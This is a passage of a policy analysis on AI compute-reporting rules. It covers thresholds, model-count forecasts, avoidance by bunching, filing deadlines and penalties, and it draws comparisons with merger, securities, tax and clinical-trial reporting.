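| US FRONTIER Act (bill in committee) | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above revenue and spending tests | Disclosure statement, transparency reports, incident reports, audits, risk summaries | Statement yearly; 72 hours for incidents; every three months for summaries | Public; Under Secretary of Commerce | $10,000 a day for no statement; $1 million per violation per day otherwise | No |

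## How does the level of a threshold change who files?

More models exceed a fixed FLOP threshold every year because developers keep making their training runs larger. According to Epoch AI, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from four at the end of 2023 to 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses these counts as the starting point for a forecast to 2028.

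### The forecast for 10^25 and 10^26

Kumar and Manning begin with the total compute that the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This figure is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, using weights they call subjective. They assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, running experiments and other work.

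The last step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The split has been fairly steady. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute, and models in the next factor of ten down used 8.6%. Kumar and Manning project this pattern forward and draw model sizes at random until they have used up the compute in each size band. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The results depend heavily on the share of the year's training compute that goes into the single largest run, since at most two developers can train at that scale if the share is half, but up to 20 can if it is 5%.

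The table gives the median result, with the 90% interval in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, while the last counts only the models released each year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
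| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Developers have to notify the European Commission about each model separately, so the Commission's workload depends on how many new models cross the threshold each year. In the median projection, about 32 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48, or nearly one a week, in 2028. The Commission could easily log one short notification a week, but it would need substantial staff to check how developers calculated each compute figure.

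Kumar and Manning tested the simulation on 2020 to 2023, years that were also in the 2017 to 2023 data they had fitted it to. The true counts fell inside the 90% intervals every time, but the overlap makes this weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate. The April 2025 count is a slightly better check. Six of the 30 models had come out in the previous two months, and at that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median but inside the interval. Only two models were above 10^26 in April, against a forecast of three to 11 by December. A count for the end of 2026 would be a much harder test.

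The forecast for 10^25 is probably too low in the later years. Epoch AI's dataset includes only notable models, such as those with many citations, a high training cost or over a million monthly users. Almost any model near the frontier qualifies, but Kumar and Manning expect a few models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, and the dataset could easily omit a model a thousand times smaller than those. On the other hand, they count some models that will never be on sale in the EU, and some that generate only images or video and may not be "general-purpose" under the Act.

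The number of developers will also grow more slowly than the number of models. If each developer had five models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, the median estimate of 81 models would mean about 16 developers, roughly as many as the US Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to cover. So the growth in filings should be a bigger problem in the EU than in the US states, where a developer registers once.

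### What US regulators lost when Congress raised a threshold

A government with too many filings to read can raise the threshold, and US merger law provides good evidence of what happens next. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies to notify the antitrust agencies before they merge, unless the deal is small. The exemption first covered deals worth less than about $10 million to $15 million, and in 2001 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in one step.

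Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared deals of the size exempted in 2001 with larger deals that required notification throughout, before and after the change. He used the larger deals for comparison because a change in the economy should have affected both groups. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers, since antitrust agencies worry most about competitors merging. The sample covered more than 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011.

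Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the rise at 324 extra mergers a year. Over ten years the companies bought in those mergers had combined revenue of very roughly $50 billion to $60 billion. The agencies could still have challenged any of these deals, because the amendment changed only which ones needed notification, but mostly they would have had to find out about them some other way.

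Companies also published less about their deals. Wollmann's follow-up paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, reports that total notifications had dropped by 70%. By the end of the period, deals with an undisclosed price had risen by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published price. Wollmann infers from the acquirers' annual accounts that most of the deals with undisclosed prices in a later sample were worth between $10 million and $100 million, so most would have needed notification under the original rules. A regulator that stops requiring a filing may therefore lose some of the public information it hoped to use instead.

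Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts the research design but objects to the conclusions people drew from it. Industry codes are usually much broader than real markets, so many of the companies counted as competitors may not have competed. The data can't separate harmful mergers from useful ones, and companies may have made more small deals because they no longer had to pay for the paperwork. Blocked mergers were also too rare to show a change in enforcement, at 13 a year before the amendment and nine after. I find these objections persuasive about harm, but they don't weaken the case that information was lost, and Stapp himself calls the evidence on investigations convincing.

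Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove a similar share of filings. Based on median forecasts for the end of 2026, the number of models above the threshold would fall from 77 to 24, or by 69%. Developers may change their behaviour less than merging companies did. US agencies can block a merger, which gives competitors a strong reason to avoid notice. A developer that files a compute notification isn't asking for permission, though it does take on other duties, including risk assessment.

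A higher threshold can also make reporting look more complete. In the earlier example, 16 of 20 developers filed. If the regulator raises the threshold so that only ten owe a declaration, and all ten file, coverage rises from 80% to 100%, but the regulator receives six fewer declarations. Anyone comparing two thresholds needs the number of filings as well as the percentage.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

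A legislature can let a threshold rise by a formula instead of waiting 25 years and then more than tripling it. Congress added such a formula to the merger rules in 2001, and since 2005 the merger threshold has grown with the national economy. It was $101 million in 2022, and Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* gives a more recent figure of $134 million.

Alternatively, officials can update the number when they think it is out of date, as European governments do with the size thresholds for company accounts. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, collected these thresholds for 12 countries. Governments generally raised them to keep up with inflation, but the asset and sales thresholds rose faster than that, so the share of exempt firms grew. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's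 threshold, and it could face the same pressure from developers who want to be exempt.

Compute thresholds are harder to index than monetary ones because compute grows much faster than the economy. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and has it rise fourfold a year, close to the recent growth in frontier training runs. If the largest run then only doubles each year, the threshold reaches 80% of it after three years. After four years the threshold is above every model, and nobody has to file. An inflation index that was wrong by a percentage point or two a year would take decades to push a threshold that far off.

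A threshold in dollars is also, in effect, indexed to the price of compute. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, used a training cost of $100 million. As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the equivalent threshold in FLOP rises without an amendment.

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would follow the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, the regulator could look up the largest existing model and require a filing for any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. This rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with 90% intervals from 6 to 35 (last column of the table). Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run would lower the median to six to eight. If the 2023 pattern holds, models within a factor of ten of the largest would still account for about 90% of the compute used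 to train released models.

The main drawback is that the threshold is harder to predict. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the 20,000-chip developer has to file for its run of 6.2 × 10^25. If a competitor then finishes a run of 10^27, the threshold doubles to 10^26 and the developer no longer has to file for the same run. The regulator could fix this by applying whichever threshold was in force when the run began.

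The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which is the kind of information it is trying to collect. If that run went undeclared, the threshold would be too low and a few extra developers would file, which is fairly harmless. An overstated declaration would be worse because it would raise the threshold and excuse other developers from filing. Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the largest run, which its developer may have reported in confidence, although rounding the published figure would help.

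There is a more basic disagreement about what the threshold is for. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice of threshold depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from the model's position relative to the frontier. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that could help with a cyberattack can still help with one after someone trains a larger model, though defenders may have better tools by then.

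For a filing as short as the EU notification, a fixed threshold still seems best. Developers can look it up years ahead, officials don't have to maintain it, and 48 short forms a year is manageable. The case for a relative threshold is stronger where each filing brings long documents or an audit, because documents from too many filers could go unread.

### Companies that stay just below

Any threshold gives a company slightly above it a reason to shrink. When enough companies do so, there are more companies than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above, a pattern called bunching. Suppose there would be 1,000 companies in each narrow size band without the rule. If a researcher counts 1,080 in the band just below the threshold and 920 in the band just above, about 80 companies, or 8% of those expected in the upper band, appear to have moved down.

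Researchers can't directly observe that the figure would have been 1,000, so they usually estimate it from years when the threshold was different, or by fitting a smooth curve to companies further from the threshold. They can then use the bunching to estimate the rule's cost, since a company wouldn't distort its business to avoid a rule that cost it nothing. But a costly rule may produce no bunching if companies can't easily change their size.

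Bernard and colleagues looked for bunching among private companies in the same 12 European countries from 2003 to 2011. A company that outgrows the "small" category usually has to publish much more, often including an income statement, and in most of these countries needs an outside audit. The audit and disclosure thresholds don't always coincide, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two requirements. They used 503,666 observations of assets, sales or staff numbers within 2% of a threshold, and checked whether the bunching moved when governments changed the thresholds.

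At least 8% of the firms that would have been just above a threshold shrank to avoid publishing an income statement, and at least 4% did so to avoid an audit. Firms that held down their assets to avoid publishing an income statement gave up about 6.5% of them on average. A firm can reduce its assets by selling unpaid invoices at a discount and using the money to repay debt, which Bernard and colleagues estimate would cost about 8% of a year's earnings.

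These companies had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities anyway, so publication added almost no paperwork. They seem to have feared that competitors would read the results. The bunching at disclosure thresholds was concentrated in the years after an EU directive put company accounts online. It was also more common among profitable and fast-growing firms, which would normally be happy for banks and suppliers to see their figures. There was no clear bunching at thresholds that required only a cash flow statement or other less revealing items.

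*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found the same behaviour among companies on US stock markets, and an earlier version (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) describes the design in detail. The thresholds for these companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. From 1992, companies with a float below $25 million could file simpler reports. From 2002, those below $75 million avoided an outside audit of their internal financial controls, and from 2012, newly listed companies below $700 million got several exemptions.

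Using annual reports from 1994 to 2018, Ewens and colleagues found bunching below all three thresholds while the rules applied. They found none in the years before or after, or at arbitrary values where no rule applied. Companies kept their float down mainly by borrowing instead of issuing shares, and did not change their operations.

The published version estimates that each rule costs companies near the threshold 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value, and that all the rules together cost the median listed company 4.3%. That total depends on how the researchers extend the estimate to companies far from any threshold, and other assumptions give totals from 2.1% to 6.3%. Although the study found substantial avoidance, disclosure cost less than internal controls. In the 2022 version, extra disclosure alone cost the median company 0.3% of its annual operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation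 and amortisation), compared with 0.9% for the rules on internal controls.

### Would AI developers do the same?

Developers have more control over compute than a listed company has over its share price. They choose the size of a training run months ahead and can stop it on any day. A developer planning 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the EU threshold by giving up 5% of its compute, which is within the range that European companies sacrificed. The 20,000-chip developer would have to stop on day 14 of 90, and avoiding a reporting duty is unlikely to be worth that. Therefore, probably only the few developers whose plans are already close to the threshold will actually cut compute.

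The competitive motive is also weaker where filings are confidential. European companies were avoiding publication, but notifications to the Commission don't go to competitors. A developer would mainly be avoiding the safety duties that come with systemic-risk status, so the audit thresholds and their 4% are the closer comparison. A public register that showed each model's compute would bring back the competitive motive.

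No one seems to have estimated bunching among AI developers, and there are too few models for the usual method to work yet. Even if all 30 models counted in April 2025 had been spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, a 2% band would have held about a quarter of a model. The forecast for the end of 2028 implies about 84 models in that range, still less than one per band. Frontier compute also grows too quickly for an earlier year to show reliably how many models should be near the threshold. With so few cases, officials would do better to read the individual files and ask developers why they stopped at the amount of compute they did.

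Regulators need information from below a threshold to tell whether developers are staying just under it. Bernard and colleagues had trouble in countries where small companies don't have to report sales or staff numbers, because they lacked data on companies below the threshold. The US state laws have the same gap, since developers below 10^26 operations don't file anything. The Commission is better placed, as it can request technical documentation for models from around 10^23 FLOP. Even so, a cluster of declared totals at 9 × 10^24 could result from either smaller training runs or low estimates, and the Commission would need the developers' training records to tell which.

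A legislature could also ban deliberate avoidance. The US merger rules forbid companies to adjust a deal's value to escape notification, and Wollmann gives this in his appendix as a reason not to expect bunching at $50 million. He couldn't test this there because people like round numbers. Exactly $50 million was the value of 293 deals, while neighbouring bands $100,000 wide held between five and ten each. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) summarises research suggesting that companies do manipulate deals to avoid scrutiny. A similar ban for AI would be hard to enforce, since a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for the size of a run.

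Developers can also produce capable models while staying below any given training-compute threshold, so the declarations could miss important models even if there were no bunching.

### Should inference compute count?

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers, and a model can often do better on a hard problem by using more compute at this stage. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. Ansari would keep training thresholds but argues that regulators also need rules for what happens after training.

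It is unclear how much compute the current declarations leave out. Kumar and Manning assume that training takes 30% of AI compute in 2028. One of their sources predicts that the share will fall to 20% by the end of 2027, while a model from Epoch AI predicts 70% in 2028. The wide range of these estimates is a good reason to ask developers for the figure.

Using inference compute to decide who must file is much harder to justify, because the total mostly measures a model's popularity. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and produces a trillion tokens a day performs 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would pass 10^25 FLOP in 50 days. The total doesn't distinguish a model that gives billions of short answers from one that works for hours on a few difficult problems, which is the case that worries people who want to count inference.

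There are practical problems as well. A developer can plan a training run but can only guess how many people will use the model. If it publishes the model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't count the operations. Monitoring individual requests in detail would also intrude on users' privacy.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference, and finds that some commercial technology is already in production for 15 of them. But he finds that they work only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

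The sensible compromise is to keep training compute as the trigger and require developers above the threshold to report inference compute too. An annual total would be enough to show whether training is becoming a small share of their compute use. Another option is a cluster test like the one in the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have covered a company with a very large cluster even if none of its training runs reached 10^26 operations.

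### Tests based on the developer

The other proposal is to base the threshold on the company instead of the model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, such as headcount. DeepSeek built influential models as a small company, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have been small by the same measures. A size test would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues do see a use for such tests where the purpose is to protect start-ups.

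One proposal is to judge any measure by when a company can know the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. Outside checks matter because companies usually decide for themselves whether they have to file. An earlier AI rule in New York left that decision to companies, and this has been linked to widespread "null compliance". By these standards, training compute does well on timing and fairly well on checking. Test results and user numbers are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available later, and people still disagree about how to measure risk.

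The FRONTIER Act would use spending on AI development alongside revenue. A test based on this spending avoids much of the objection to general size tests, because it leaves out a bank that is only trying a chatbot. It also counts experiments and failed runs that the compute total excludes. Auditors already examine company spending, although they may not separate out the AI share.

Who has to file also depends on how a law combines its tests. The US states and the FRONTIER Act apply the heavier duties only to developers that meet both the compute test and the financial test, so each added test reduces the number of filers. If a law instead required any developer that met either test to file a declaration, a company that spent billions on AI but reported no run above 10^26 operations would still have to file and state its largest compute total. The regulator could then question that figure.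 A few more companies would have to fill in forms, but they could easily do so.

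## What do filing deadlines do to completeness and accuracy?

Filing deadlines are either event-triggered or periodic. The EU's systemic-risk notification is event-triggered. Developers must file it within two weeks after a model meets the compute condition or after they know that it will. A listed company's annual report is periodic, due a set number of days after each financial year ends, even if little happened that year.

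Legislators also have to decide whether developers should report a training run before it starts or after it ends. A developer that files beforehand can only forecast how much compute it will use, but officials can ask questions while the plan can still change. If it files afterwards, it can report the actual figure from its logs, but by then the model exists and may already be on sale.

### When the regulator hears about a 90-day run

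The 20,000-chip run ends after 90 days, having used more compute than the EU threshold but less than the one in the US state laws. Suppose its developer approves the plan and books the chips on 1 December, then starts training on 1 March.

| Date | What happens | Compute used so far (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Developer approves the plan and books the chips | None |
| 15 December | EU notification due, if the two weeks run from the plan | None |
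| 1 March | Training starts | None |
| 15 March | Total passes the EU threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 29 March | EU notification due, if the two weeks run from the crossing | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 29 May | Training ends | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 23 July | Total would have passed the US state threshold if training had continued | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. A notification may be due before they are certain, as soon as they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to meet the threshold.

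If the developer counts from when the run crosses the threshold instead, the Commission finds out almost 15 weeks later, with about a third of the training done. A larger cluster can do more training before the Commission finds out. With 100,000 of the same chips, a run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day and reach about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of the two-week notification period.

Counting the deadline from the plan is weak because only the developer knows when it made the plan. A developer that files on 29 March can claim that it didn't expect to pass the threshold until it had passed it. A contract for the chips would be good evidence against this claim, but the Commission would have to ask for it. The guidelines' list of what a notification should contain doesn't include the date of the plan or the first day of training. Without those dates, an official can't tell whether a notification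 is late. Adding both to the form would fix this with almost no extra work.

Filing late doesn't postpone the developer's other duties. The Commission treats the systemic-risk duties as starting when the model met the condition, regardless of when the Commission finds out.

Early notice makes the figure less accurate, because utilisation or the length of the run may differ from the plan. If the developer extends training by 30 days, the total rises to 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third above the forecast and outside the Commission's 30% margin, even though the developer filed honestly. Article 52 doesn't require developers to update the figure, but the Commission requires a new notification from a developer it has excused from systemic-risk status if the relevant facts change substantially.

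### What US companies did with less time

AI law is too new to show what happens when a regulator shortens a deadline, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened its deadline for annual reports twice in the 2000s. Registered companies used to have 90 days after their financial year ended to file the report, called a Form 10-K. For years ending from mid-December 2003, companies with a public float of at least $75 million got 75 days. From December 2006, those above $700 million got 60 days. Companies below $75 million kept the 90 days, so researchers can compare companies of different sizes under different deadlines.

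Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) found no increase in late filing linked to either cut in the deadlines, after adjusting for company size, debt, losses and other differences. Their paper, *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness*, examined 38,414 annual reports for 1999 to 2006, 9% of which were late. The rate was 8% for 2002 and 7% for 2003, the year of the first cut.

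The late-filing rate doubled to 14% for 2004, when auditors first had to report on many companies' internal financial controls. About half of the companies that disclosed serious control weaknesses filed late, compared with 4% to 6% of the other companies under the shorter deadlines. The state of a company's records seems to have mattered much more than having 15 days more or less to file. An earlier study of 103 late filers found more lateness after the 2003 change, again among companies with weak controls. However, it identified late filers by the notices of lateness they sent the SEC, and Impink and colleagues point out that not every late company sends one.

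The first deadline change seems to have reduced accuracy. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* examines misstatements that began right after each change, since those are the ones a new deadline could have caused. These misstatements became more likely among companies whose deadline moved from 90 to 75 days. The largest companies showed no such increase, either then or when their deadline fell to 60 days.

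*Audit time pressure and earnings quality* (Lambert, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern using the length of each audit. The quality of reported earnings fell only where the auditor actually had fewer days to finish. The fall was larger among the smaller companies subject to the new deadlines, and larger after the first change than the second. The researchers also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, whose answers suggested that when time is short, auditors do worse at checking complicated valuations, such as pensions and goodwill, and at settling corrections to the accounts.

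A third group of results covers how useful the reports were to investors. In *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, Doyle and Magilke (2013) measured how strongly the market reacted to each annual report, reasoning that more informative reports should produce bigger reactions. For smaller companies, the reaction weakened when the deadline fell to 75 days. For larger companies, it didn't change at 75 days and grew stronger at 60. A conference paper on foreign companies listed in the US, *The Effect of Shortened Reporting Lag on the Usefulness of Form 20-F*, also found a stronger reaction only for large companies. Market reactions depend on both how fresh and how reliable a report is, so they are weaker evidence about errors than the misstatements are.

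The evidence that earlier deadlines lower reporting quality is mixed. *Regulating the timing of disclosure* (Bryant-Kutcher, Peng and Weber, 2013) examines the same acceleration of filing deadlines, and later researchers cite it among the studies that found lower quality. But Impink and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found no consistent evidence of this. The results by company size are consistent enough that the effect on smaller filers is probably real, though "smaller" here still means a listed company with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors.

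Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017), in the working paper *Accounting Restatements*, offer a plausible reason. Much of the cost of a good accounting system is fixed, so it makes financial sense for a small company to buy a worse one and accept more mistakes. They rated each company's accounting resources by how far ahead of its deadline it filed and how many spelling errors its report contained, then compared companies that had just grown large enough to face a shorter deadline with similar companies that were still slightly too small. In that comparison, the estimated chance of later having to correct the accounts was 8.2% for the tenth of companies with the fewest accounting resources and 4.5% for the tenth with the most.

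The damage may not last, since misstatements among the mid-sized companies became less likely again after the internal-control rules took effect. Companies may have needed a year to adjust, or the new checks may have caught mistakes that the shorter deadline was still causing. If the second explanation is right, misstatements could persist when a regulator shortens a deadline without adding checks.

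The new deadlines also hurt some companies they didn't cover. According to *Unexpected Consequences*, companies that kept the 90-day deadline waited longer for their audits if their auditor had many clients on the shorter one. AI developers could face similar delays if a few outside testers or auditors serve the whole industry and the largest developers' deadlines all fall in the same month.

An annual report is far longer than a compute notification and needs an audit. A developer that has booked chips for 90 days already has most of the information it needs to forecast its total compute, so two weeks should be plenty for the first notice. The SEC evidence is more relevant to filings that require new measurements, such as red-team results, or a final total that includes rejected synthetic data and reinforcement learning. For those, a short deadline would probably lead developers with few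 staff to file on time but with more mistakes. Those mistakes might also go uncorrected for longer than mistakes in company accounts, because investors and analysts can't read a confidential filing.

### Short deadlines for sudden events

US companies also file a Form 8-K when something important happens, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. This filing is more like an AI notification than the annual report is. In August 2004 the SEC cut the deadline for most events to four business days, down from between five and 15 days, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Changes to Form 8-K Disclosure Rules Affect Corporate Innovation* (2023).

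Watkins (2022), in *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness*, compared filings that were likely to be rushed by a deadline with filings that weren't. Her abstract, reproduced by the University of Notre Dame, attributes greater disagreement among investors to a drop in the length of the rushed filings and in the quantitative information they contained. The loss of numbers is worrying for compute reporting because the regulator mainly wants a number. A compulsory field for the figure would prevent some of this, although a rushed developer could still enter a poor estimate.

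Research cited by Impink and colleagues found that companies filed about 95% of 8-Ks on time between 2005 and 2007. This rate isn't comparable to the 91% for annual reports because it leaves out events that companies never disclosed. Every listed company owes an annual report by a date that anyone can work out, so researchers can spot a late one even if the company says nothing.

### Filing in stages

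A regulator can ask for a little information quickly and the rest later. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does this for breaches of personal data. An organisation must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. It should describe what happened, roughly how many people the breach affects, the likely consequences and what it is doing about them. If it doesn't yet know all of this, it can send the missing details in phases "without undue further delay", though the law sets no date for the last phase.

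US annual reports have a similar arrangement with a fixed second deadline, so researchers can check whether the full report arrives. A company that can't finish its report on time must send the SEC a short notice explaining why within one business day of the deadline. It then automatically gets another 15 days.

Impink and colleagues found that companies completed the first stage, sending a notice, for 94% of late reports. Half of the reports with no notice were only a day late. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, only about a third of late filers sent a notice. The researchers suggest that market pressure grew once the notices went online, where investors could see them immediately.

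The second stage, meeting the extended deadline, was less reliable. Of the 3,204 late reports that followed a notice, 742 (23%) missed the extended deadline as well, and 287 (9%) arrived more than 60 days after the original one. Companies are also too optimistic about their delays. *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences*, by Bartov and Konchitchki, examines late quarterly and annual reports using data on 2,115 companies over nine years, according to NYU Stern's *Late Financial Filings Come at a Cost*. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, reports that 87% of the filers said they would finish within the extra time and that 36% of those didn't. This failure rate may be higher than 23% partly because quarterly reports get only five extra days.

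Of the 3,292 notices that Impink and colleagues collected, 712 gave no meaningful reason for the delay, even though share prices fell by about 1.4% on average when a company left the reason out. The law firm Olshan reports that in April 2021 the SEC charged eight companies that had hidden the full reason for their delays, which was that they were correcting earlier accounts.

These failure rates are probably too high for compute reporting, because companies that need an extension are often already in trouble. If every developer filed in two stages, most of them would not be. However, a listed company that stays late can be delisted, and no AI law has an equivalent threat. These figures also measure only whether a report arrived, and a report can be on time but incomplete.

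Staged filing suits compute reporting well because the developer learns different things at different times. For the 20,000-chip run, it knows the planned total and its method in December, but knows the actual utilisation, and whether it extended the run, only at the end of May. A first notice could therefore contain the forecast, the date of the plan and the expected last day of training, and a second could give the measured total 30 days after training ends, around 28 June in this case. Once the Commission had the first notice, it would know when to expect the second and could send a reminder if nothing came. This would be harder under the GDPR's wording, since nobody can say exactly when a delay becomes undue.

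### A quarterly return or one notice per model?

The US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal would have required companies to report by a fixed date each quarter, while the EU asks for one notice per model. The two are about equally demanding for a developer that trains one very large model a year, and they differ most in what officials can infer when a company files nothing.

Under the EU's approach, a year without a notification could mean that a developer trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP or that it ignored the rule. Under the US proposal, a company that had reported once would have had to file a return for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to state that it had nothing to report. With 15 companies on the list, the department would have expected 60 returns a year. If only 57 had arrived, it could have identified the three missing returns and contacted the companies that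 owed them.

Under the US Commerce Department's proposal, a company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). An official who found a blank field could have asked the company to fill it in without first deciding whether the company had broken the law. The EU's notification has no standard correction period.

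Quarterly filing can produce later reports than a two-week deadline. Suppose returns are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and a developer plans a 150-day run that will just exceed 10^26 operations. If it approves the plan on 1 December for a 1 March start, it reports on 15 January, six weeks before training. If it approves the plan on 20 January instead, it doesn't have to report until 15 April, by which time the run has used about 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the EU's two-week deadline, the report would have been due on 3 February. The US proposal reduced this problem by covering activity planned for the next six months, so any run planned at least a full quarter ahead would have appeared in a return before it started.

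Evidence from company accounts gives little reason to think that more frequent reporting alone makes information available sooner. Butler, Kraft and Weiss, in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, used 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973 and found little difference between quarterly and half-yearly reporters in how fast accounting information reached share prices. Quarterly returns could be more useful to an AI regulator, which has few other sources of information, than to investors, who have plenty. Even so, the better argument for quarterly returns is that a gap in the filings is easy to see.

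The two approaches also work together. A developer could notify the regulator within two weeks of planning a run, report the measured total after training, and confirm every quarter that it has reported everything above the threshold. The confirmation could be a single sentence. Sixty confirmations a year would take officials very little time, and the developers involved have the resources to send them.

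A nil return, which states that a company has nothing to report, can be false, although an executive who might be willing to skip a notification may hesitate to sign an untrue statement. Under the US proposal, a company could leave the list of filers after seven quarters with nothing to report, then start a large run without reporting it. Officials would be no more likely to notice than if the company had never filed.

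## Do penalties for late or missing filings bring more of them in?

AI laws mainly use fines to enforce filing deadlines, ranging from a reported $1,000 a day in New York to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. Nobody has yet had to pay one for a missing AI filing, so the evidence on whether they work comes from clinical trials, company accounts, income tax and a group of Israeli day-care centres.

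### The sum a company would do

Economists usually start from the deterrence model, which Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. In its simplest form it describes a company that cares only about money. The company files if

cost of filing < chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty

Filing takes staff time, but for a large developer the bigger burden is probably the scrutiny and any safety duties that follow. A developer that doesn't file is less likely to be fined than to be detected, because a regulator that spots a missing filing may decide not to impose a fine.

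Suppose filing costs a developer $2 million. A penalty of $1,000 a day adds up to $365,000 in a year, so the developer saves money by not filing that year even if it is certain to be caught. The penalty would take about five and a half years to reach $2 million. With a single fine of $15 million, filing is less expensive on average if the chance of having to pay the fine is above about 13%.

This assumes that a developer that pays the penalty no longer has to file. If the regulator also makes it file, getting caught costs the penalty plus the $2 million. The $15 million fine is then enough if the chance of getting caught is above about 12%, which is little changed. The $1,000 a day, which was never enough before, is now enough if the chance is above 85% (2 divided by 2.365). So a small penalty can work if the regulator nearly always catches the developer and then makes it file.

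A developer that means to file eventually only has to compare the daily penalty with the value of a day's delay. If it wants to avoid officials' questions until its model is on sale, it might be willing to pay $30,000 in penalties to file a month late.

*How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (De Neve, Imbert and colleagues, 2020) adds to the model the taxpayer's dislike of breaking the rules, which encourages filing, and the effort of complying, which discourages it. In this expanded model, a regulator can get more filings without changing the fine, by making the form easier or by persuading people that they ought to fill it in. The paper's experiments, described below, tested both approaches.

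Even this version leaves out several reasons why companies file. Missing a deadline can damage a company's reputation, and CMS's *Holding companies to account*, a law firm's note on British accounts, warns that a missed deadline may also let lenders withdraw credit. A court can order a company to file, and the company can then no longer choose to pay the fine instead. Directors may be personally liable, which they weigh differently from a fine on the company. Many companies also file out of habit, without calculating whether it is worthwhile. These all make filing more likely, so the simple model should underestimate how many companies file.

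### Clinical trials: a large fine that nobody has paid

US law requires the people responsible for certain clinical trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within 12 months of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The duty resembles a compute declaration because expert organisations must report technical information that they already hold and may prefer to keep private.

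Congress passed the law in 2007, but *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* says the power to fine came from a rule issued in 2016. The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A year at that rate comes to $5.5 million. If filing cost $2 million, the expected fine would exceed that cost when the chance of paying it was above 36%.

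The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty, first sends a "pre-notice" asking the recipient to correct the problem, then issues a public notice of noncompliance. Anyone who hasn't corrected the problem within 30 days of the public notice may be fined. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight public notices since 2021. The FDA lists all eight on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page, where the column for penalty amounts is empty. Because the chance of paying a fine has so far been zero, the size of the fine hasn't changed the expected penalty for noncompliance.

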